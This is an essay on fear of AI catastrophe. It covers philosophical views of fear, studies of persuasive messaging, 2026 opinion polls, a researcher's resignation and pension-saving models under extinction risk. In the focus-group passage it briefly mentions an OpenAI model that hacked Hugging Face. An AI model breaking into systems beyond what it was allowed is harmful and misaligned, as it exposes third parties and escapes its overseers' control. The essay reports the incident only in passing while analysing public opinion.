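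The exercise also suits some people better than others. Joseph Carlsmith's colleagues, who accepted the danger from AI but felt almost nothing, could use it to make their feelings match their beliefs. It would be a bad idea for someone who is already more afraid than her evidence warrants, because picturing a catastrophe more vividly gives her no information about how likely it is.

### Paralysis, exploitation and the cost of delay

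Jonas doesn't say who should be afraid or how much, and Ferguson asks whether the duty applies even to children, and from what age. A sensible amendment would tie the duty to power. Aristotle thought that people who fear too little are typically those with wealth, strength and many friends. With AI, the duty would then fall on the heads of companies and governments long before the pharmacist's son.

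A more familiar objection is that fear paralyses. Ferguson lists despair, fatigue, resentment and stubborn denial among its possible effects. Jonas could answer that fear is only a "first word" that shows people what is at stake, after which they should deliberate. Aristotle thought fear makes people deliberate, though he also compared hot-tempered people to servants who rush off before hearing the whole order. Ferguson doesn't think Jonas's answer is enough, because Jonas offers little guidance on how to move from fear to good decisions rather than to despair.

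People can also exploit others' fear. Aristotle advised lawgivers to make faraway dangers seem close, so that citizens would guard the constitution like sentries on night duty, and a tyrant can use the same technique. Jonas is easy to criticise on this point because he thought that survival might require a temporary loss of freedom and that a well-informed tyranny might cope better than a liberal democracy. The historian Richard Wolin replied that anyone considering such measures must first produce compelling evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Nathan Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the remarks about tyranny as a warning, meant to make people act early enough to avoid needing a tyrant.

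That may clear Jonas, but others could still exploit public fear. An AI company could use it to win rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and a government could use it to justify surveillance. A danger can be real even if somebody gains from the fear of it, but the public then has a reason to look for evidence from people who don't gain.

Fear can also hide what caution costs. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent one in ten of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur in the world each year. Delaying it by a year would then cost 6 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost 8.1 billion. Counting only people alive now, the delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by more than:

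6 million / 8.1 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

If someone puts the risk at 10%, the delay would need to remove less than a hundredth of it to be worthwhile, which a year of safety research might well achieve. At 0.1%, the delay would need to remove about three quarters of the risk, which is much harder to believe. Two equally frightened people could therefore have good reason to disagree about a pause, and nobody can settle the question by how afraid they are. The one in ten figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out the unborn people Jonas cared about most. Counting them would greatly strengthen the case for delay.

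### Do frightening messages lead to action?

Jonas claims that only feeling moves people to act, but Ferguson complains that he made this psychological claim without empirical evidence. Campaigners have since tested a similar claim for AI.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they want the public to press for regulation of AI. They suggest the warnings failed because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected with their own experience. The first reason relies on terror management theory, some of whose main findings other psychologists have had trouble replicating. Internet searches are more direct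 evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a public statement about the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (extinction or something comparable). Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. On average, messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

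This method only ranks messages against one another, so the theme that came last might still have moved people. Participants also only said what would make them act, and didn't have to do anything, such as sign a petition. Focus groups cast some doubt on the top-ranked theme too. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

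The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts the same three reasons and looks for support in people's behaviour. It contrasts the turnout at the world's largest AI safety protest with that at town halls about data centres, which drew so many people that some meetings had to move outdoors. Its claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years is more doubtful, because Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60%, and both sources cite polling by the Seismic Foundation.

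This evidence is more about extinction than about fear. A message about a chatbot that encourages a child's suicide is frightening too, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children worked better when they stressed the risk. Fear may well move people when the danger feels close. Aristotle similarly observed that people don't fear what is very far off. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is a possible counterexample, because it affected public opinion and policy even though the nuclear war it showed had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

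An experiment with 1,200 Americans varied the emotional tone of warnings about AI catastrophe. Fearful messages raised people's estimates of the danger the most. Hopeful messages did more to raise support for regulation, partly because they made regulation seem likely to work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Campaigners might therefore do better with fear if they want a pause and with hope if they want ordinary regulation.

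Changing people's opinions seems fairly easy. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes a pilot study in which 100 people spent an average of three minutes on short explanations of catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

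The Harvard event at which Nate Soares spoke in March 2026 had a smaller effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it. The average rise was 12 percentage points among those who had heard only a little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it. The study had no control group, and Soares co-wrote it. It asked about probabilities and priorities rather than fear, so the audience may have left more convinced but no more afraid.

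Leading up to a distant catastrophe can make it feel closer. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the firm held in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about what they heard. The most successful story began with present problems such as lost jobs, harm to children and loss of privacy, then moved on to the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, and only then turned to catastrophe. Conservatives and liberals of both sexes responded well. That is useful to a speechwriter, but a favourable reaction in a focus group does not show that people would vote or make a phone call over the issue.

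None of these studies followed frightened people to find out what they did next or whether it helped. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to reduce the danger mostly end up making the systems more capable, which he thinks makes things worse. If he is right, fear can lead people to act in ways that increase the risk they were afraid of.

### Living with the fear

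The harm to the person who is afraid is easier to see. *feelings about the end of the world*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes someone who became depressed for a couple of months because AI was progressing faster than they had expected. Mowshowitz observes that many people cope by keeping what they know about AI separate from the rest of their thinking and living as if the risk didn't exist. He thinks this wastes opportunities for them and for the world, but is much better than missing out on the important things in life, wrecking their finances or sinking into despair.

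Soares recommends something less drastic. He compares a person's mood to a meter of grimness, which many people try to match to the state of the world, like a film detective who grows grimmer as the kidnapped child's danger increases. But the meter has perhaps seven to twelve settings, and if it tracked the troubles of billions of people, it would always be at the maximum. He thinks people should match it to the work in front of them instead, becoming more serious when the work gets harder and relaxing when they can. They can know how bad things are, resolve to do something about it and still enjoy a picnic.

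Soares gives this advice even though he thinks human extinction within a decade is more likely than not. He also gave up two thirds of his salary in 2014 to work on the problem. In *What does it do to your daily life*, from If Anyone Builds It, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky say that living under such a threat doesn't have to make anyone stupid or stop them living fully. His view is compatible with Fritz's, because he gives prudential reasons for changing a general mood and never says that fear of AI doesn't fit. But his work gives his worry an outlet, and a person without one may find the picnic harder to enjoy.

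Others who expect a catastrophe find such advice incomplete. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* revisits suggestions its author published in 2022, which included being gentle with yourself and not acting rashly or alone. The author still agrees with them but says they don't fully address the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everything you value within a decade or two.

Therapists have begun to offer advice as well. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) interviews Jenny and Justin Matthews, who treat anxiety and say that more of their clients now worry about AI. They recommend reading less about AI, reading out of curiosity rather than out of worry, and putting time and energy into what you can control. For physical symptoms such as a tight chest, they teach an exercise in which you name five things you can see, four you can feel,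 three you can hear, two you can smell and one you can taste.

The evidence for this advice is thin. The couple draw on their own practice and cite no trial of any of these methods on people who fear an AI catastrophe. The tips take little effort and are unlikely to do much harm, so the pharmacist loses little by trying them. Jenny Matthews suggests concentrating on what you can control "until we have more concrete, undeniable information." This may be good advice for sleeping better, but it is a poor way to decide whether AI is dangerous, because undeniable information about a catastrophe could arrive too late to help. Avoiding all reading that starts from worry would also lose one of anxiety's few benefits, which is that it prompts people to find things out. The pharmacist could keep reading as long as it might change what she believes or does, and stop when she notices that she is reading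 the same story again.

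## How afraid are the public and AI researchers?

Many people shared the pharmacist's worry. Hubinger gave his estimate in reply to a colleague's resignation. Within a week, pollsters asked Americans whether AI would destroy humanity, and most said there was a real risk. Far fewer people seem to feel anything like the hiker's fear of the bear.

### The resignation and the reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In his post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building it sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put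 the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best.

The story spread quickly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the exchange the next morning. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon's post got more than 125 million views, although X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen.

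The two men made different claims, though a reader could easily confuse them. "Could" can mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance, and Coxon's deadline was much closer than Hubinger's. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only a 3 or 4% chance by the end of the decade.

Coxon told the news site Axios that he resigned after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a way to raise the company's value. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was worried about what the pressure to win would do later. Readers therefore learned that a well-placed person was alarmed and found models increasingly hard to monitor, but they did not learn of managers breaking a safety rule.

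### What the polls asked

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of this risk believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

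CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll from a few days later, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the highest figure of the month, with 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

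Two polls from earlier in the year can be compared with these. In the spring, YouGov asked about the end of the human race. In early summer, the magazine The Argument ran a poll, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Poll | Date and sample (2026) | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April, 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 18% very, 27% somewhat concerned |
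| The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said likely |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS and YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will harm people on their own | Most worried |
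| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

These answers are hard to convert into probabilities. One person may call a 2% chance of extinction a moderate risk because the loss would be so great, while another may reserve the word for a 30% chance. The 17% who chose "almost certain" seem to put the risk higher than nearly every expert. But the question was about AI *eventually* destroying humanity, so some of them may have been thinking of the next thousand years.

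Others may have picked the worst answer because they dislike AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reads the result partly as a sign of how deeply people have come to dislike AI. CBS found some support for that reading, because people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who are angry with those companies may not give them the benefit of the doubt about extinction.

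### Did September make people more afraid?

The share of people who were concerned appears to have jumped from 45% in the spring to 73% in September. But the first figure comes from YouGov and the second from Quinnipiac, and they asked different things. It is easier to agree that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than to be concerned that AI will end the human race. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% took it, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who did give one, the figures are:

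YouGov: 45 / 83 ≈ 54%

Quinnipiac: 73 / 98 ≈ 74%

So the "not sure" answers account for about 8 points of the 28-point gap between the polls. The wording, the people each pollster reached and the events of September could each explain part of the remaining 20, but we can't tell from the two polls how much each contributed.

A better test is to ask the public the same question before and after the event. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, about the same as in March. This is evidence that the public did not turn against AI in general after Coxon's post, but people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about AI in their daily lives.

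Concern about extinction was growing before Coxon resigned, so the wider change in opinion didn't begin with the news story that started the pharmacist's fear. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 American adults from late 2024, in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. By spring 2026, the figure in YouGov's survey was 45%.

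Polls published later in the autumn don't show whether any rise in September lasted. In October, Chapman University published its yearly survey of what Americans fear, and AI made the top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. However, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, the interviews with 1,221 adults took place between 7 and 21 April, five months before Coxon resigned. It was also the first year Chapman asked about AI, so AI could not have made the list before.

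A Russian poll does date from after the episode. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,800 adults between 3 and 6 November, in which 59% said fears that AI could escape human control were justified and 31% said they were exaggerated. The share who thought the fears justified was 68% among those over 60 and 49% among those under 30. There is no earlier round to compare it with, and American news may have had little effect on Russian opinion. The question is still an unusually good one because it comes close to measuring whether people think fear is warranted, which they can believe without feeling afraid.

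### "Concerned" and "afraid"

YouGov's spring survey asked people to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. The most common answers were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%). Only 23% ticked "scared", the same share as ticked "hopeful". In the same survey, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race, so roughly half or more of them did not describe themselves as scared.

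Headlines often ignore the difference between thinking a risk is large and being afraid of it. Someone can say that smoking carries a significant risk of cancer without being terrified of cigarettes. The Politico poll asked people how big they thought the risk from AI was, but Landymore (2026) wrote about it under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

The Chapman survey measures how afraid people are, but not of extinction. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) compares two of its results: 51.9% of people were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, and 51.8% were afraid or very afraid of a loved one becoming seriously ill. In a sample of 1,221, that difference is about one person. As Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* points out, the survey's margin of error is nearly four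 points, so the order of the third to tenth fears is uncertain. The percentages also show only how many people have each fear, not how strong it is. For example, a mother who is mildly afraid of election fakes but dreads her child's next scan would add one to both totals.

The wording can even produce inconsistent answers. In another YouGov survey, 41% of people were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% for AI alone. The gap could be chance, but the general question should have drawn clearly more people, because it covers AI as well as other technologies such as nuclear weapons. Naming a particular danger seems to make it easier to worry about, as it probably did for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

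None of these questions measures how often people think about an AI catastrophe or whether they sleep badly because of it. The Argument's poll gets a little closer to behaviour, because voters also named their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not name it.

This leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. So about 7% of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5% of other voters. Rounding makes these figures rough, but people who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a top political issue.

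Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. That doesn't justify his title's claim that they "don't care". Voters could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay her rent may choose housing and wages whatever she expects from AI. She may also doubt that any politician could prevent the catastrophe. Still, if a quarter of voters felt anything like the fear that likely extinction seems to call for, it is hard to believe that so few would name AI.

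People may also lack firm views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans twice in 2026, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that their relative positions stayed the same. So many people changed their answers, in ways that cancelled out. Some had probably changed their minds, while others may have had no settled opinion and simply gave a different answer the second time. Answers about extinction, which most people have less reason to think about, may well be no steadier.

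### Liberals, conservatives and the same evidence

Liberals have become more likely than conservatives to be concerned about AI causing human extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows a similar split on a milder question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share of all adults who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was again 52% in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, however, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans.

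Theapparent gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September. In Politico's poll a few days earlier, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) adds that 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. The website Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI and found that politics had no significant effect on people's overall concern. All its data on people's backgrounds explained only 8% of the differences between them.

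Liberals and conservatives have lived through the same three years of AI development, so if both groups had simply been following the evidence, their levels of concern should have moved in roughly the same direction. Some of the change therefore probably has other causes, such as what each side's politicians say. Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and made AI development a priority. That gives his supporters a reason to be calm and his opponents a reason to be alarmed, but it isn't evidence about AI. We can't tell from the polls which group is closer to the truth. Liberals may have responded to the evidence while conservatives haven't, or both may have mostly responded to Trump.

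### What an hour of argument does

Greater familiarity with AI isn't consistently linked to more or less fear. In Chapman's survey, 46% of people who used AI tools every week feared AI's effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used them. But in the 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. Using a chatbot to plan a holiday is a very different experience from reading about superintelligence. In both surveys, people's existing attitudes may also have determined how much they used AI or read about it.

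The event at Harvard in March 2026 is more useful here because the same people answered before and after it. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people chose their estimate from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Moving up one range in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points, so the average would rise by 6 points, as it did, if three in ten people moved up one such range and nobody else moved.

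Newcomers and self-described experts arrived with similar estimates. When they left, those who knew more about the subject tended to give lower estimates than those who knew less. The share who were very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%, with the biggest increase among people who had heard only a little about the subject before.

Newcomers should change their views more than experts, since they have more to learn from an hour's discussion. But they had also just heard a practised advocate make his case, and had little chance in a single evening to find out which objections he didn't answer. Their higher estimates are therefore easier to defend than their greater confidence. Someone who has just discovered that a question is hard might reasonably become more worried but less sure of her answer.

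Kestin and Soares surveyed people who had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people across the two. Before Soares spoke, 93% of those 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did.

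The question also told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely without outside interference, which rules out most of the ways a government might prevent a catastrophe. The audience's estimates, with a median in the 60–80% range by the end, are therefore of the risk under that assumption, not the overall risk. Someone who expects strict regulation could answer 70% and still put the overall risk at 35%.

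### What clients tell their therapists

Therapists see people distressed enough to ask for help, whom opinion polls can't identify. Several therapists have told reporters that more of their clients now bring up AI, but most of the worries these therapists describe aren't about extinction.

Infobae (2026) summarises a Washington Post article in which specialists say people's most common fear is losing their jobs. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, explains that people who lose a job can lose their sense of purpose and part of their identity as well as their income. Other people are frightened because they can no longer tell what is real. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's annual report on the state of AI, says most anxiety about AI concerns more immediate things than a superintelligence taking over the world.

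These reports are easy to misread because therapists often use "existential" to describe a loss of meaning or control rather than a risk of extinction. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quotes the psychologist Yuxin Sun, who says that the "existential dread" some people express often comes from having lost control and any sense of meaning. The psychiatrist Tracy Foose told the Washington Post that she felt a kind of existential terror when she learned that companies could copy her face and voice. She feared a convincing fake of herself, not extinction. When Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, says she has never seen an existential threat like this one, she could be using the word in either sense.

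The two fears also call for different help. Wright suggests that anxious people try a free chatbot or take an introductory course, so that AI becomes a tool they can use instead of a vague menace. That may well reassure an accountant who is afraid of falling behind at work, but it does much less for someone who fears systems that nobody has built yet. The sociologist Sherry Turkle's comparison with depression about the climate fits this second fear better. People with that kind of depression feel that something is deeply wrong and that nothing they do will help.

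Therapists hear more about AI threatening people's work than about extinction, but YouGov's spring survey found more concern about extinction. In the survey, 45% of all adults were concerned about the end of the human race, while 36% of employed people were concerned that AI would cost them their job or reduce their hours or pay. Concern in a poll may therefore be a poor guide to distress. A likely explanation is that people are reminded of their job worries every day at work, but worry about extinction mainly when somebody asks. Clients may also choose to raise problems they think a therapist can help with, and few would expect a therapist to reduce the risk of extinction.

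These accounts are limited evidence. They come from a handful of therapists, at least two of them in or near the centre of the AI industry, and the articles don't report how many clients raised the subject or how badly it affected them. But they do show that some people suffer over AI. The pharmacist would probably find a therapist who had seen the problem before, though perhaps not her version of it.

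### Researchers who live with high estimates

In the large 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction, which measures fear no better than answering "concerned" in a poll. A researcher who answers 10% may be terrified or may feel little fear. The main evidence about researchers' feelings is what they say about themselves and each other.

Coxon writes in his post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to seem sensible in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". He worked among them for three years, so he had the chance to hear it. But he doesn't say how many people he means, and somebody about to resign out of alarm may notice and remember alarmed conversations more than dull ones. Frightened people may also be more willing to confide in a colleague who shares their view.

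The difference he sees between the two companies complicates his claim. He says many people at OpenAI have not fully taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic, he says, understand it but feel trapped in a race and believe nobody else would act responsibly if they dropped out. If he is right, many of the people closest to the technology are calm because they haven't thought hard enough about it, and others keep working on it despite what they think. Joseph Carlsmith's colleagues, who accepted the arguments without feeling frightened, would be a third group.

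Hubinger said publicly that he was worried and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem, but he stayed at the company and went on leading research meant to solve it. Coxon agreed with him that AI could kill everyone but left, so fear alone can't explain their different choices. The decision also depends on whether a researcher thinks his work lowers the risk or speeds up the race, so a frightened researcher can have a reason to stay and a calm one a reason to leave. Resignations are therefore a poor measure of how afraid researchers are, although Mint notes that both companies have lost other prominent people over disagreements about safety.

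Researchers can protest whether they stay in their jobs or leave. Coxon ended his post by urging other researchers to demand different conditions instead of keeping their heads down. He thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, but he called himself optimistic about the potential for coordination. He thought agreements between American AI companies to control the pace had become more viable, though he didn't feel that we were on track to prevent a global race. His alarm doesn't seem like despair, because he treated it as a reason to act and thought action might work.

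Other accounts range from a forum writer who was depressed for a couple of months to Soares, who expects extinction but still recommends going on picnics. Some researchers have changed their plans for savings or children. These people all chose to write about their feelings or agreed to talk to a reporter, and a researcher who rarely thinks about extinction has little reason to do either, so the accounts are weak evidence of how common such feelings are. They do show that a high estimate of the risk doesn't determine how a person will feel.

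## When should the fear change a decision about one's own life?

Nate Soares thinks AI will probably kill everyone within ten years, and he has stopped saving for retirement. Roman Yampolskiy sounds even more certain that AI will cause human extinction, yet he saves as much as he can. The pharmacist faces a milder version of the same choice when her employer asks how much of next year's salary she wants to pay into her pension. About two weeks after Coxon's resignation, The Irish Times asked in the headline of *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) whether to invest in a pension at all.

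That headline seems to combine Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's deadline, so a reader who planned her savings around it would be assuming more than twice Hubinger's yearly rate.

### Which decisions depend on a catastrophe

A decision should respond to an AI catastrophe only if its payoff depends on whether or when one happens, and only as far as the probability supports. Suppose the pharmacist is choosing between options A and B, and p is the probability of a catastrophe before the payoff arrives. The expected advantage of A is:

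(1 − p) × (advantage of A without a catastrophe) + p × (advantage of A with one)

If one option is better than another by the same amount whether or not a catastrophe happens, the probability of catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. This is true when a mother decides whether to take her son to the climbing wall on Saturday. The probability does matter when she decides how much to put into her pension, because money she saves is worth more to her than money she spends now if she lives to retire, and worth nothing if she doesn't.

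Many other decisions bring benefits that a catastrophe would cancel if it came first. The table shows how much of their value these benefits keep, assuming the yearly hazard rates from earlier stay constant.

| Benefit arrives in | 2023 survey's median (0.05% a year) | Hubinger (1.05% a year) | Soares (6.9% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | over 99.9% | 99% | 93% |
| 5 years | 99.7% | 95% | 71% |
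| 20 years | 99% | 81% | 25% |
| 40 years | 98% | 66% | 6% |

Different kinds of medical care belong in different parts of this table. A filling stops a toothache this week, so no estimate of AI risk is a reason to skip it. A screening test that mostly prevents deaths twenty years from now is worth about a fifth less to somebody who accepts Hubinger's estimate, but it is probably still worth having if it is quick and cheap. If one of the pharmacist's customers stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets because he expected AI to kill him anyway, he would be making a mistake even if Soares's rate were right, because the tablets could prevent a stroke next year.

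The risk of an AI catastrophe mostly has no bearing on everyday trust, such as trusting a neighbour to return a ladder. But existing AI does make it harder to know whether a voice on the phone is really a relative's. The forum post *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* advises people never to send money in response to an urgent message without checking through another channel. This is good advice even for someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero, because it protects against fraud. The post also suggests keeping a week or two of food, water and medicine, which would help in a long power cut but not in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

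### How much to save

A simple model shows how much an AI catastrophe should affect saving. Imagine a person whose life has two equally long periods, work and retirement. She has resources W and sets aside an amount s for retirement, which she has a probability S of reaching. She cares equally about both periods, and the value of spending in each is its logarithm, so doubling her spending adds the same amount of value whether she is rich or poor. She wants to maximise:

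ln(W − s) + S × ln(s)

One more pound of spending now adds 1/(W − s), and one more pound of saving adds S/s. She has the best balance when these are equal, which gives:

s = SW / (1 + S)

If she is certain to reach retirement, S is 1 and she should save half of W. With a 10% risk of catastrophe per decade for three decades, S is 0.9³, or about 73%, and she should save 42%. With a 50% risk per decade, S is 12.5% and she should save 11%. Interest doesn't change these shares. A higher return makes each pound she saves grow more, but she also needs to save fewer pounds, and with logarithmic value the two effects cancel.

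All these shares are larger than most people's because the model makes retirement as long as working life, so the comparison between them is more useful than their size. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate and expects the risk to continue at that rate should save about a sixth less than someone who expects no catastrophe.

Most people will also have something else to live on in old age, such as a state pension or an old workplace account. If this is worth y today, on top of W, the best amount of new saving is:

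s = (SW − y) / (1 + S)

This reaches zero when y equals SW. Suppose the pharmacist's other retirement wealth, y, is 40% of W. With no risk of catastrophe, she should save 30% of W. With a risk of 10% per decade she should save 19%, and with a risk of 50% per decade she should save nothing. The more someone already has for old age, the more sharply a given risk should cut their new saving. But on Hubinger's estimate, the pharmacist could justify stopping altogether only if y were at least 73% of W, which is a lot for someone in mid-career.

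The logarithm also makes poverty less terrible than many people think. It implies that if your spending halves, an extra pound becomes twice as valuable to you. Someone who dreads poverty more might think it becomes eight times as valuable. Leaving interest aside, she should then spend the cube root of S times as much in retirement as she does now, instead of S times as much.

| Risk per decade | Chance of reaching retirement in 30 years | Share saved, logarithmic value | Share saved, stronger dread of poverty |
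|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 73% | 42% | 47% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |

This hardly matters at Hubinger's rate, but it triples the answer at Soares's. Two people who accept the same high estimate and make no arithmetic mistakes could therefore save very different amounts because one is more afraid of being old and poor.

### Six researchers and their pensions

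In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety experts for their estimates of the risk and what they were doing with their money. According to Mint, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put the chance of extinction at 99.9% over the next century. That sounds far worse than Soares's 50% in ten years, but it implies almost exactly the same constant hazard rate:

−ln(0.001) / 100 ≈ 6.9% a year

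Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports Yampolskiy's explanation that there is a 0.1% chance of survival and he would rather not be poor if humanity survives. On its own, this is a weak reason to save. In the model, a 0.1% chance of reaching retirement justifies saving a thousandth of W with logarithmic value, or 9% with the stronger dread of poverty. But 0.1% is the chance that humanity survives a whole century, and he will reach retirement age long before then. If he were fifteen years from retirement, the same hazard rate would give him a 35% chance of reaching it, and he should save about 26% of W even with logarithmic value.

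His estimate also assumes that humanity won't fundamentally change course. If he thinks it might, his overall estimate is lower than 99.9% and the case for saving is stronger. According to the Greek newspaper Imera's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), he can afford the maximum contributions while avoiding luxuries, so he may not have to give up much that he wants in order to save.

Soares could be just as reasonable. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he still has the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, that he opened at Google, though he told a podcast that he hadn't paid into it for a decade. If his retirement is thirty years away and the risk stays at 6.9% a year, he should stop saving once his account and other old-age wealth reach an eighth of W, which is $100,000 for someone with $800,000 to spend. The reports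 don't give his balance, but he could have saved part of the amount he needs during a few years as a Google engineer. The pay cut he took when he left also reduced that amount by making W smaller.

The two men could also differ about when the danger will come, which affects how much to save. On Soares's figure, someone who thinks that all the danger falls in the next ten years, and that survivors will be safe, has a 50% chance of reaching retirement and should save a third of W. Someone who expects the danger to continue at the same rate should save 11%. Soares's "more than 50%" might also mean 90%, in which case a person should save 9% even if the danger ended after ten years. Yampolskiy might expect most of the risk he predicts for the century to come after he has retired.

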